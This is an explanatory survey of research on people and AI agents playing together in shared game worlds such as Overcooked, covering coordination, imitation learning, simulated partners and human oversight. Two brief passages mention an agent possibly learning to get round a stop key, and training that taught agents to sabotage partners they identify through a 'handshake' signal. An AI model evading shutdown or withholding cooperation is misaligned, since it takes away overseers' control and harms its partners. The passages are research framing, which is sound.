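# People and AI agents in shared real-time virtual worlds: what live play shows about assistance, cooperation, value inference and oversight

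## What a shared live world is and what oversight means in it

A shared live world is a simulated environment in which people and AI agents act at the same time, see what the other does, and have to deal with the results. Most are video games or simplified copies of them. Researchers use these worlds to study how well an agent helps a person, how the two divide the work, and how much the agent can work out about what the person wants. The results bear on whether people can keep control of AI systems that act alongside them, which is a practical question in AI safety.

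### A kitchen with two cooks

The standard example of a shared live world is Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the commercial game *Overcooked* set in a small kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it. Suppose a person at a browser controls a chef in a blue hat, and an AI agent controls one in a green hat. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, and the soup cooks for 20 timesteps (ticks of the game's clock). One of them fetches a dish, fills it at the pot and carries it to the serving counter, which earns both players the same 20 points. At each timestep, a player can move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves depending on the tile in front of the chef. Onions and dishes never run out, and the chefs cannot stand on the same tile. A round in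 the original experiments lasted 400 timesteps.

The recipe is easy, but coordinating with the other cook is hard. If the pot needs one more onion and both chefs go to get one, one trip is wasted. If they meet in a narrow passage, one of them has to back up. Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens to bring out these problems. One is so cramped that the chefs keep colliding. In another, neither chef can serve a soup alone because neither can reach everything needed.

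Each player in this kitchen, human or AI, has a policy, which is the rule by which the player chooses an action from what it has observed. The person in the blue hat has one too, though nobody can write it down. The reward is the number an agent is trained to maximise, here the points for soups. In self-play, copies of the same agent control both chefs during training. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate. For example, both chefs can circle the kitchen clockwise, or both can circle it anticlockwise. Self-play tends to fix one convention more or less by accident, so an agent that has only played with its own copies may walk into a person who circles the other way.

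Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work well with a partner never met in training. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can lack this ability even when they play well with a familiar partner. In one kitchen of Overcooked V2, a harder successor to the 2019 game, self-play agents averaged 154 points with the partner they had trained with, but minus 55 with a partner from a separate run of the same training. Scores can fall below zero because a wrong delivery loses 20 points. Coding agents, which are language models that write a policy as a program, test it and revise it, have since nearly closed that gap. Programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 138 with their own partner in that kitchen and 137 with programs from other runs. Both partners in these games were software, so the figures don't show how a person would have fared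 in place of one of them.

Overcooked V2 also removes the full view of the kitchen. According to *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), each chef sees only a five-by-five patch of tiles and the recipe changes during play, so a player can know something that the partner does not.

Minecraft, a game of exploring and building in a world made of blocks, adds space, longer tasks and talk. In *EMIP*, Terao, Sagara and colleagues (2026) built a Minecraft platform where several people and several agents act and speak at once. They can interrupt each other or carry an object together, so that each carrier's steps move it for everyone. Team games such as Dota and Capture the Flag add opponents, which makes the score harder to interpret. As Carroll and colleagues pointed out, a team with an AI member may win through the agent's individual skill, with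 little coordination.

### What a recording leaves out

Recordings are quicker and cheaper to use than live sessions between people and agents. An offline dataset is a fixed recording of past behaviour. For each of their five kitchens, Carroll and colleagues kept between 12 and 17 games in which two people had cooked together. A researcher can use such data to train a model by behaviour cloning, in which the model learns to predict the action the human player took in each recorded situation. The trained model can control the green chef. It can also serve as a human proxy, a stand-in for the person in the blue hat while another agent is trained or tested.

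A recording doesn't show how a person would respond if a new agent did something that nobody in the recording did. Suppose that in every recorded game the green chef carried soup straight through the narrow passage and the blue chef stepped aside. If a new agent stops and waits at the entrance, the person might go first, wait as well, or decide that the agent has broken down and start doing all the work alone. A longer recording of the same two people probably wouldn't include this situation either. A researcher can guess at the response or build a model to predict it, but in a live kitchen the researcher can record what the person does. People also learn during a round, so their response in the tenth minute may differ from their response in the first.

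Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) describes training agents in a virtual playhouse full of toys and furniture, where people moved about, set tasks in their own words and chatted with the agents. The researchers first trained agents to imitate recorded play between two people. Without that step, the agents moved at random and talked nonsense, and nobody could give them useful feedback. People then played live with the agents and marked moments of progress and error. The researchers trained a model on those marks and used its scores as the reward for further training by trial and error. Agents trained only by imitation succeeded at building towers 28% of the time. One round of feedback and training raised that to 57%, and a second raised it to 72%, compared with 61% for human players.

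The jump from 28% to 57% is weak evidence about the effect of live data alone, because the training method changed at the same step. The rise from 57% to 72% is better evidence because the method stayed the same and the second round added people's judgements of what the improved agent did. However, the agent also received more training in that round.

### How copying errors compound

A further weakness of copying recorded play is that even an agent that rarely departs from the recorded path is likely to do so during a long round. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a departure, the agent completes a 400-step round without one only about 2% of the time (0.99⁴⁰⁰). Across all rounds, it averages about 97 steps before it first departs or the round ends.

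The number of bad steps in a round depends on whether the agent returns to familiar ground after a departure. If it always returns at the next step, a 400-step round contains about four bad steps on average. If it never returns, every step from the first departure on is bad, and the average rises to about 303. A copy ten times as accurate, with an error rate of 0.1%, would still average about 70 bad steps in this worst case. Doubling the round to 800 steps would more than triple that average, to about 250, because a longer round gives the agent more chances to make an error and leaves more steps after it.

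Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the general result behind this. A model trained to imitate, with error rate ε on recorded situations, can make up to T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps, so mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use, which in this case results from the model's own mistakes.

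For example, Carroll and colleagues found that their copied players in the 2019 kitchens sometimes got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into each other, while nothing in the kitchen changed. Unlike a person blocked by a colleague, the copy needed a hand-written rule, which made it take a random action after three timesteps in the same position.

A better-founded remedy requires somebody to be present. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) let the learner play, asked the expert what the right action would have been in each situation the learner reached, added the answers to the data and retrained. With this procedure, which they called DAgger, mistakes grow with the task's length rather than with its square, provided that the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps.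 The kitchen mostly meets that condition, since an onion left on the wrong counter can go into the pot a moment later.

Plain copying from recordings does not usually reach this worst case, however. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that its mistakes can also grow only in proportion to the task's length. This holds when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the model uses one rule throughout the task, and training penalises the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Under those conditions, and without further assumptions, asking the expert live brings no guaranteed gain. When they trained copies to control a simulated walking robot and to play an Atari game, the copies did not do worse relative to the expert on longer tasks.

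This result may offer little reassurance about the kitchen, because the proof assumes that the model can represent the expert's policy. A small model with one fixed rule is a poor fit for a person who varies from moment to moment and learns the partner's habits during the round. For experts who act partly at random, Foster and colleagues found that error growth with the square of the length can be unavoidable unless a condition much like recoverability holds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, still lists states caused by the policy's own errors as a gap common to all forms of behaviour cloning.

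DAgger and related methods correct an imitation-trained agent's own errors, but they do not show how a person will treat an agent that plays unlike any human. Finding that out requires a person to play with the agent.

### Four parts of oversight

Oversight is a person's ability to see what an agent is doing, correct it, stop it and set its goals. Most official definitions include seeing, correcting and stopping, in varying words. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when needed, whether by correcting an output, halting a process or retraining the whole system. *Article 14* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can monitor it, interpret and override its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Anthropic's document on how it wants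 its Claude models to behave asks them not to undermine the ability of legitimate overseers to "adjust, correct, retrain, or shut down" AI systems.

Setting goals counts as oversight because people exercise much of their control over an agent before it acts. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little real-time monitoring. They revised plans with their agents before work began and configured the agents in advance to prevent particular mistakes.

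A shared world lets a researcher measure something about each part of oversight, though not equally well. To measure seeing, the experimenter can pause the kitchen, ask the person what the green chef will do next, and check the answer against what the chef does. Several tools are meant to improve these predictions. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Minecraft testbed in which a person can replay a session from the agent's viewpoint and ask a chatbot questions about it.

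Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tested both seeing an agent's policy and correcting it. They wrote the policy as a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions about the kitchen that ends in actions such as "get an onion". Some of their 50 participants could edit the tree between rounds. Teams with an editable tree did better than teams who could only look at one. But opaque neural networks made better teammates than the trees did, and every trained agent scored below a simple hand-written strategy for sharing the work. The experiment therefore measured, in soups, how much performance teams lost by using a policy that people can read and change. Participants made their corrections between rounds, when they had time to think, and correcting an agent during a round is a harder test.

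To study stopping, a researcher needs only a key that freezes the green chef and a log of how long the person took to press it and what the agent did meanwhile. Speed matters a great deal, and Paleja and colleagues changed the game so that both players moved in step because the agent's superhuman speed could otherwise dominate the score. Where the agent stops matters too, since Article 14 calls for a halt "in a safe state" and a chef frozen in the only passage blocks the kitchen. With a stop key, a researcher can test whether people can stop an agent in time. Testing whether an agent would learn to get round the key takes a separate experiment, with a game in which the agent loses reward when it is halted.

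In *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025), players set an Overcooked partner's goals through three controls, one each for putting onions in the pot, plating soup and delivering it. Each control could be set to discourage, neutral or encourage. Participants rated the partner as more effective and more enjoyable when they could dictate its behaviour this way. These ratings reflect what people like, and the study shows that a researcher can vary control over goals while keeping the game the same. People often leave their goals unstated, though, and the agent then has to work them out from what people do or say, which is called value inference. An assistance game models this mathematically as a two-player game in which the person and the assistant share one goal that only the person knows at the start.

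All of these measurements concern oversight during or between rounds of play. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight from slower layers, in which developers look for drift over days or weeks and compliance officers enforce rules. A kitchen game that ends after 400 timesteps provides little evidence about those slower layers.

### Where researchers disagree

Researchers hold three competing views of what these worlds are for. Some, drawing on the 2019 Overcooked experiments, think only live play shows how people and agents adapt to each other. Others think sufficiently varied simulated partners can replace people in training. A third group starts from assistance games and thinks an assistant should treat the person's goal as unknown. Sceptics doubt that results from any game apply outside it. The four groups disagree about whether recordings can predict how an agent will perform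 with a live person, whether a teammate that wins is a good teammate, whether values can be inferred from how people play, and whether a person can supervise agents that act faster than people do.

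## The view that only live play shows how people and agents adapt to each other

People who share a task with an unfamiliar agent change how they play as they learn its habits, and the agent may adapt in turn. Researchers who favor live play argue that this adjustment strongly affects how well the pair performs, and that neither a recording nor a fixed model of a person can show it. Their main evidence is a 2019 kitchen experiment by Carroll and colleagues, who tested agents first with a model of a person and then with people. The same kind of agent did best both times, but by a smaller margin with people.

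### Why a partner's mistake costs more in a cooperative game

By 2019, agents trained by self-play had beaten human experts at Go, StarCraft and Dota without playing against people in training. Carroll and colleagues suggested that the agents could win despite their unfamiliarity with human opponents because the games were competitive.

They illustrated this with two small games in which the agent moves and the person replies. In the competitive game, the person wants the agent's payoff to be low. The agent goes right, expecting a reply that leaves it with 3 points, but the person makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because the best reply there would give each of them 8, but the person chooses the other reply and both get 1, the worst possible result.

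Let R(a, h) be the agent's payoff when it makes move a and the person replies with h. In the competitive game, a careful agent picks the move that maximizes min_h R(a, h), which guarantees it at least that payoff whatever the person does. In the cooperative game, an agent that assumes a perfect partner picks the move that maximizes max_h R(a, h), but both players get the same or less if the person replies differently. Trained agents only approximate these plans, so the guarantee is only approximate in a game as large as Dota. Still, an agent can do well against people without predicting them, while an agent that cooks with them delivers fewer soups whenever it predicts them badly.

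Self-play can also produce conventions that no person would guess. Carroll and colleagues cite agents trained on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can give each other only limited hints. These agents came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable.

### Training with a model of a person

For the test with people, Carroll and colleagues compared three kinds of agent, all trained by trial and error. The first trained by self-play. The second came from population-based training, in which three agents trained with one another and the researchers repeatedly replaced the weakest with a copy of the strongest, slightly changing the copy's training settings. The third, a human-aware agent, trained to score as highly as possible with a behaviour-cloned model, built from recorded human play, as the other chef. Agents that trained with a competent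 model from the start tended to let it do all the work, so in four of the five kitchens the researchers began with self-play and phased the model in.

The five kitchens make coordination hard in different ways. Cramped Room gives the chefs little space, and in Forced Coordination neither chef can serve a soup alone. In Asymmetric Advantages, each chef is better placed for some jobs than for others, so the pair does best by dividing the work to match. Coordination Ring is a loop that both chefs have to travel round. In Counter Circuit, the way round is long and passing onions over a counter is quicker, though this is not obvious to a newcomer.

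For each kitchen, the researchers randomly split their small set of recordings of human pairs into two halves. They used one half to build the model that the human-aware agent trained with and the other to build a separate human proxy for testing, so that the agent would not be tested with the same partner it had trained with. They also trained a reference agent with the proxy to estimate the highest score any partner could reach with it.

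The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated human play. The human-aware agent did clearly better with the proxy and came closer to the reference score.

The researchers also tested planning in two kitchens. A planner did well when it knew exactly how the proxy would act, but when it relied on the model from the other half of the recordings, it often got stuck in a loop with the proxy for the rest of the round and earned little or nothing. Both halves came from the same small pool of players, so even a slightly wrong model of the partner could ruin a precise plan.

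### Sixty people in the same kitchens

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played all five kitchens with only one kind of agent. The human-aware agent scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. The overall difference between agents was statistically significant (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). F is the ratio of the variation between the three groups to the variation within them, and would be about 1 by chance alone. In direct comparisons, the human-aware agent outscored both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01).

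The 224 exceeds the number of participants because the analysis counted rounds, and one person could contribute five. Rounds by the same person tend to be alike, so the evidence is probably weaker than these p-values suggest. The researchers also removed 41 rounds in which the person did nothing, the round ended early, or the person seemed to be testing the agent, for example by getting in its way. With those rounds included, the lead over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06). There were good reasons to remove them, but testing an agent to see where it fails is also part of live play, and a proxy trained on cooperative games would not do it.

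The human-aware agent's lead was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues guessed that people had learned to work around the inflexible agents. The proxy could not do this because its policy never changed. Such learning would mostly raise the scores of the self-play and population-trained agents, since people had less need to work around the human-aware agent.

The researchers had seen people adapt to the agents. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-trained agents kept to one route to the serving counter, even when a person stood in the way. People worked this out and kept clear. In Coordination Ring, these agents usually acted as if traffic should go one way round for a given part of the job. They kept colliding with people who came the other way until the person backed off. The human-aware agent kept to its route when it carried a plate to the pot, but tended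 to adapt to the person's route when it carried onions.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot. While the person was busy filling the bottom pot, the agent would stand and wait for them to deliver a soup from the top one. A person who notices this can go back to the top pot, but a fixed proxy will keep filling the bottom one for as long as the recorded players would have.

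Carroll and colleagues presented these observations as speculation, and the smaller lead has other possible causes. The proxy and the training model came from the same pool of recordings, so the human-aware agent had an easier test in simulation than with people. The researchers also improved their training settings after the live study but updated only the simulated results, so the two sets of scores come from slightly different agents. A single 400-timestep round in each kitchen also leaves little time to see anyone learn. A better test of the conjecture would have the same person play with the same agent many times.

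### People adapt to agents that stay the same

McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, ran a study of this kind to demonstrate their software for browser experiments. Each participant played 20 rounds with the same partner in a copy of Cramped Room. After excluding inactive players, the researchers had 18 pairs of people and 23 people who each played with a self-play agent.

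The human pairs delivered more soups as the rounds went on. The scores of people paired with the agent did not change significantly, but these people gradually took over more of the deliveries and seemed less inclined to fill the pot. The agent's policy was fixed, so a steady trend over 20 rounds must have come from the people.

McDonald and Gonzalez suggested that people kept learning but that this didn't show in the score, because the agent could do most of the work alone. There was still room to improve, since two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 dishes a round, well above the mixed pairs. People therefore adapted without helping the team. The pay may have contributed, since the bonus was three cents per dish and some participants may have thought that only their own deliveries counted. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately, and they presented the study as a proof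 of concept rather than a definitive experiment.

A card game gives stronger evidence that people adjust to a particular partner. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) used *The Mind*, in which two players try to lay all their cards in ascending order without communicating. The cards run from 1 to 100 and players don't take turns, so the only clue to a partner's hand is how long the partner waits. Each of 150 people played ten levels with one of five programmed partners. One partner waited half a second for every step between the last card played and its own lowest card, so with 20 on the table and 50 as its lowest card, it would wait 15 seconds. Other partners treated the player's waiting as evidence of a high card, and one acted at random.

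The researchers knew each partner's rule, so they could tell who was adapting to whom. People adapted to their partner over the course of the game. None of the AI models, including GPT-6 Astra, adapted efficiently, although the strongest matched or beat people at getting the cards in order. A team's success rate therefore may not show a difference in adaptation, just as the soup count did not in Cramped Room.

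People can also change what they ask for. In Google DeepMind's virtual playhouse, for example, they gave weaker agents easier tasks.

### Agents that adapt in return

During a round, an agent can also try to work out what kind of partner it has. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent called TALENTS that does this. The researchers recorded games between software agents, trained a neural network to summarise each player's way of playing, and grouped the summaries into strategy types. They then trained TALENTS to respond well to each type.

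When TALENTS meets a new partner, every strategy type makes a prediction of the partner's next action. Each type c has a weight w_c and incurs a loss ℓ_c, which is larger the less probability the type gave to what the partner did. The agent multiplies each weight by exp(−ηℓ_c), where η sets how fast it learns, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then shares a small fraction α of the total equally among all K types:

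w_c ← (1 − α)w_c + α/K

The agent plays its response to whichever type has the largest weight.

The sharing step helps the agent adapt to partners who change strategy. Suppose there are two types and each timestep doubles the odds in favour of the one that fits. Without sharing, the odds after 20 timesteps are about a million to one, and if the partner then switches, the agent needs another 20 timesteps to get back to even odds. With sharing and α = 0.02, no weight can fall below 0.01, so the odds never exceed 99 to 1 and the agent needs only seven timesteps. The researchers tested this by swapping one software partner for another halfway through a round. A version of the agent without the sharing step failed to catch up and scored lower in the second half.

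In the live study, 119 people each played three four-minute rounds, one with TALENTS and one with each of two other agents. TALENTS earned significantly higher team scores than both (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003). People also rated it more fluent to work with and more trustworthy than the simpler of the two. The researchers slowed all the agents to human speed, because the game runs ten steps a second and people take only three or four actions in that time. With software partners, TALENTS did worse than the simpler agent in a kitchen modelled on Forced Coordination. It can also adapt only to partners who resemble those in its training data. The scores don't show how much of the gain came from the agent tracking the person and how much from the person adjusting to the agent.

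*CooT* (2025) reports a study that gave people longer with each partner. In Coordination Ring, 36 people played four blocks of eight rounds, with one agent per block. One of the agents adjusted its play based on earlier rounds. Half of the participants chose it as their favourite, and many said it improved as they played.

Adapting is harder when both players do it at once, because each is responding to a partner who is also changing. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) studied this in a kitchen where two players, each supplying one ingredient, had to agree on one of three salads without talking. If both switch to the other's choice at the same time, they still don't match, and this can happen repeatedly.

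NestRL trains agents in layers. The first layer consists of hand-designed players with fixed strategies. The researchers trained a second layer of players to adapt to these, then trained the final agent with the second layer, which had stopped learning but still responded to its partner's actions. This keeps the two sides from developing conventions that only they share. By contrast, agents that learned side by side succeeded 100% of the time with their training partners and 18.75% of the time with others. The second-layer players had learned to wait and see what their partner chose, so the final agent learned to choose first.

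In the last test, 25 human participants each played two rounds of five attempts with NestRL and two with PACE, an earlier adaptive agent. Teams with NestRL delivered a salad in 79.6% of attempts, against 52.0% with PACE (p = .024). NestRL's success rate rose over the five attempts in a round while PACE's stayed flat, and this difference was also significant (p = .008). Participants also rated NestRL as more adaptive.

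Biswas and colleagues attributed the rise to the agent adapting to the person. Practice at the game alone is an unlikely explanation, because the same people played with both agents. But people may instead have adapted to NestRL because they found it easier to read. Another of the team's results is some evidence against the view that only live play shows how people and agents adapt to each other. With software partners that adapt, NestRL had succeeded 82% of the time and PACE, trained in its usual way, 56%, both within about four percentage points of the live figures. The close agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that the main fault of the 2019 proxy may have been that it could not learn, and researchers can build simulated partners that can.

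### Partners that can talk

In the kitchen studies, players could communicate only through their actions. In *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026) paired people with a language model, GLM-4.6, that could also chat. Each pair had to colour four boxes to match four reference boxes. Some colours came from materials that needed an axe and others from materials that needed a pickaxe, and each player had only one of these tools. The researchers recorded 77 sessions with 27 people.

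The researchers used other language models to search the logs for five behaviours: considering the partner's situation, planning around the partner's actions, reflecting on one's own actions, attributing beliefs or feelings to the partner, and asking for clarification. On the whole, the agents showed these behaviours both with people and with other agents. Across all sessions, they most often reflected on their own actions, the behaviour that has least to do with the partner, and least often attributed beliefs or feelings to the partner. The automatic coding reached only fair to substantial agreement with a single human annotator, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

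One published excerpt shows an adjustment that would be hard to find in a recording of two people. A player, apparently the human, asked the agent for its axe. The agent tried to hand it over, but the game doesn't let players give each other tools. Later in the session, the player instead told the agent where to use the axe. In a survey, participants liked that the agents announced their plans and took the initiative. Some wanted less praise from them, and some had to give such detailed instructions that the session no longer felt like working together.

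The behaviour counts cover only what the agent did. Each participant played two to five sessions, so the logs could show whether people's instructions changed with experience, but Shaji and colleagues did not analyse this.

### Whether a noisy partner would do as well

Carroll and colleagues themselves raised another explanation for the human-aware agent's success. Their model of a person acted partly at random, so training with it exposed the agent to a wider range of situations than self-play would have. Perhaps any noisy partner, even one unlike a person, would have made the agent just as robust.

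They thought this unlikely for two reasons. Population-based training should also make agents more robust, yet agents trained that way had the same trouble with people. Planners, which can work out a new plan from any situation, showed broadly the same pattern. The first argument is weak because the population consisted of only three agents with the same type of network. The researchers accepted that enough variety might recover most of the lost performance, and proposed testing this by training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens.

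In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of variety with software partners. They trained twenty agents by self-play, meaning that each agent played only with copies of itself. Ten of them began each training round in a situation taken from games between different agents. The table shows how many more points agents scored with their own copy than with an agent from another training run.

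| Kitchen | Gap after ordinary self-play | Gap after varied starting situations |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 |

In the three kitchens where the gap was large, varied starts removed between 40% and 87% of it. Much of what had looked like a clash of conventions was therefore unfamiliarity with the situations a new partner creates.

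In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) came close to running the experiment proposed in 2019. They trained one agent by self-play on kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts, and then had people play with it. It scored higher than agents trained with a population of partners, and people rated it above every other agent in the study, although it was trained without human data. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the kitchens and the software partners. In a live test with 73 people, their agent outscored five others, including one trained by Fictitious Co-Play, a method that uses software partners of varying skill.

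These results weaken the case for training on human data, but they don't show that software partners can replace people in testing. Cramped Room has almost no coordination problems by the measure in the table, yet Gessler and colleagues found that the 2019 agents, including the human-aware one, struggled there when a person did something as simple as leaving plates on several counters. Some stood still in a corner, and others kept picking up the same onion and putting it down.

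## The view that varied simulated partners can replace people in training

An agent that freezes when a person leaves plates on the counters has probably never trained with a partner who does that. Recordings of people can supply such a partner, but some researchers think software can too. If an agent trains with simulated partners whose habits, conventions and skill levels vary enough, a person's behavior should resemble something it has already seen, even if it has never encountered a person. This would save the cost of recording people for every new task and avoid the privacy problems that recordings can raise.

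Live tests have supported this view. In 2021, an agent trained only with software partners outscored a 2019-style human-aware agent when both played with people. Several later methods have outscored the 2021 agent.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) argued in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that a new partner can surprise an agent by following a different convention or by being much better or worse at the game than the agent expects. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, prepares an agent for both.

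The researchers first trained 32 agents by self-play. These agents differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the starting values of the neural network, and they never met one another. The researchers saved three versions of each: one before any training, one when it earned half its final reward, and one at the end. This gave them 96 partners. They then froze all 96, so that none could learn any more, and trained a new agent with partners drawn from this pool. If J(π, p) is the average score when policy π plays with partner p, the new agent learns the π that maximises

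(1/96) Σᵢ J(π, pᵢ)

In game theory, this is called a best response to the pool.

The seeds supply different conventions because each of the 32 self-play agents settles on one independently. The early versions supply weak partners, since an untrained agent does little useful and a half-trained one makes soup slowly. They require no extra training because every agent passes through these stages as it learns to play well.

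Freezing the pool of partners, as in NestRL, keeps the group from developing its own convention, because only the new agent can adjust. No single routine works well with all 96 partners, so the agent has to use its network's memory to work out what kind of partner it has during a round. The drawback is that a frozen partner, unlike a person, never learns the agent's habits.

Strouse and colleagues tested which kind of variety mattered by removing some of it. The table shows the average number of soups a pair delivered in 540 timesteps.

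| Test partner | All three versions in the pool | Finished versions only | Finished versions with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agent | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Without the early versions, the agent was nearly useless with an untrained partner and less than half as good with the human proxy. Varying the size of the partners' networks and whether they had a memory recovered only part of the loss.

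The number of seeds mattered less. When trained with only four self-play agents, each saved at three stages, the new agent delivered 8.4 soups with the human proxy, far more than when it was trained with 32 finished agents. Increasing the number of agents from 32 to 128 raised deliveries only from 10.6 to 10.8. In these kitchens, practice with weak partners seems to have helped more than practice with many conventions.

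### The test with 114 people

In the live study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute rounds, four in each of the five kitchens, for a bonus of ten cents a dish. After every two rounds, they reported which of their last two partners they preferred.

Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with the human-aware agent (t(1707) = 7.8, p < .001), where t is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error. They also beat teams with self-play agents, with agents from a group of 32 that had trained with one another, and with a Fictitious Co-Play agent trained without the early versions.

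People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to all of these, but only narrowly to the human-aware agent (p = .047). The human-aware agent and the agents from the group of 32 did not differ significantly in soups delivered with people, yet people clearly preferred the human-aware agent (p = .003). Training with a model of a person apparently gave it some quality that people liked but the score didn't measure.

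The players' logged behaviour helps explain the scores. People stood still much of the time, which partners rarely do in self-play training but often do when an agent trains with beginners. In kitchens with two pots, people and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally (the agent used its favourite 55.5% of the time), while the other agents strongly preferred one. One participant noticed that some partners moved around them while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

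The comparison used very little human data. Strouse and colleagues had recorded five games in each kitchen and used half of that data to build the model that the human-aware agent trained with. The study shows that training with 96 software partners can work better than training with one model built from two or three games per kitchen, but not how an agent would do after training with models of hundreds of different people.

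The method also used some human data indirectly. The researchers trained the agent without human data, but they settled on 32 self-play agents after seeing how pools of different sizes did with the human proxy, which was based on recordings of people.

### Making partners differ on purpose

Random seeds leave the variety of conventions to chance. Several of the 32 agents may settle on the same one, and a convention that many people use may never appear among them. Rewarding partners for acting differently from one another doesn't solve this, because two chefs can take different routes to the same pot and still divide the work in the same way.

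Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, counted two conventions as different only if a player following one did badly with a player following the other. Their method, CoMeDi, trains conventions one at a time, starting with one from ordinary self-play. It trains each later convention to score well with a copy of itself and badly with the earlier convention most compatible with it.

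Training of this kind can go wrong by teaching an agent to recognise partners from other conventions and stop cooperating with them. Suppose the blue chef starts each round by putting a plate in an odd place, and a copy of itself has learned to pick the plate up. If the plate stays where it is, the blue chef has a partner from another convention. It then stops cooking, because training rewards it for doing badly with such a partner. Sarkar and colleagues call the signal a handshake. The handshake makes the new convention look different from the old one, although the two may divide the work in exactly the same way afterwards.

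They prevented this with what they call mixed-play. For the first part of a round, the players' actions come partly from the new convention and partly from the old one. At a random moment, without notice, both players switch to the new convention, and from then on they earn points for doing well. A chef that sees an untouched plate can no longer tell whether sabotage will pay. If p* is the most compatible earlier convention and M is the score after the switch, the new convention π maximises

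J(π, π) − αJ(π, p*) + βM(π, p*)

where α and β set how much the second and third terms count.

The researchers tested this in a small game where two players on a row of five spots try to land on the same spot, and stepping off the row ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed-play (β = 0), a player stepped off in 16% of games that paired the new convention with the old one. With β = 0.5, nobody did, and the new convention got a perfect score when paired with a copy of itself. With β = 1, the new players followed the same path as the old ones in 24% of games, so too much mixed-play can undo the variety.

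Sarkar and colleagues trained a single Overcooked agent on eight conventions and tested it with 25 people in the Coordination Ring layout. It scored 3.68 on average, against 2.48 for a version without mixed-play, 2.24 for an agent trained with partners that merely acted differently, and 2.08 for self-play. Participants averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, slightly less than with the agent (p = .045).

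The researchers then looked at which of the eight conventions people had followed. In about half of the situations in the live games (2,349 of 5,000), people's play clearly matched one convention. Half of those matched the first, which came from plain self-play, and three of the other conventions almost never appeared. Twenty of the 25 people followed the first convention more than any other, though nobody stuck to one throughout. The researchers needed live games to learn which of the conventions CoMeDi had found were ones people commonly use.

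The number of possible conventions can also grow too quickly for seeds to cover. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different goal, so there are 24 ways to assign the goals. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play with a pool of 30 partners scored 987 with copies of itself but 236 with agents from other runs.

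Kang and colleagues made the training partners more varied by blocking certain situations, such as standing on a particular tile. A partner loses points when it comes close to a blocked situation, so it has to find another way to do the job. Changing what is blocked produces a different partner. Blocking something essential, such as picking up a plate, would produce a partner that can't do the job, so the method gradually learns to block essential actions less often. The final agent trains half with copies of itself and half with these partners, and earns the ordinary reward. In the four-goal game, it scored 982 with its own copies and 957 with agents from other runs.

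In a live test, 40 people played one-minute rounds with seven kinds of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with blocked partners scored highest in every kitchen, bumped into people least often per soup delivered, and got the highest ratings for coordination.

### Varied kitchens in place of varied partners

Jha and colleagues varied the kitchen instead of the partner. They used a small game to explain why this might work. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and have to step onto different green squares. Self-play agents settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner who learned the opposite. Fictitious Co-Play can teach an agent to take whichever square the partner leaves free. But that agent has only seen the squares in one place, and it fails if they move even slightly.

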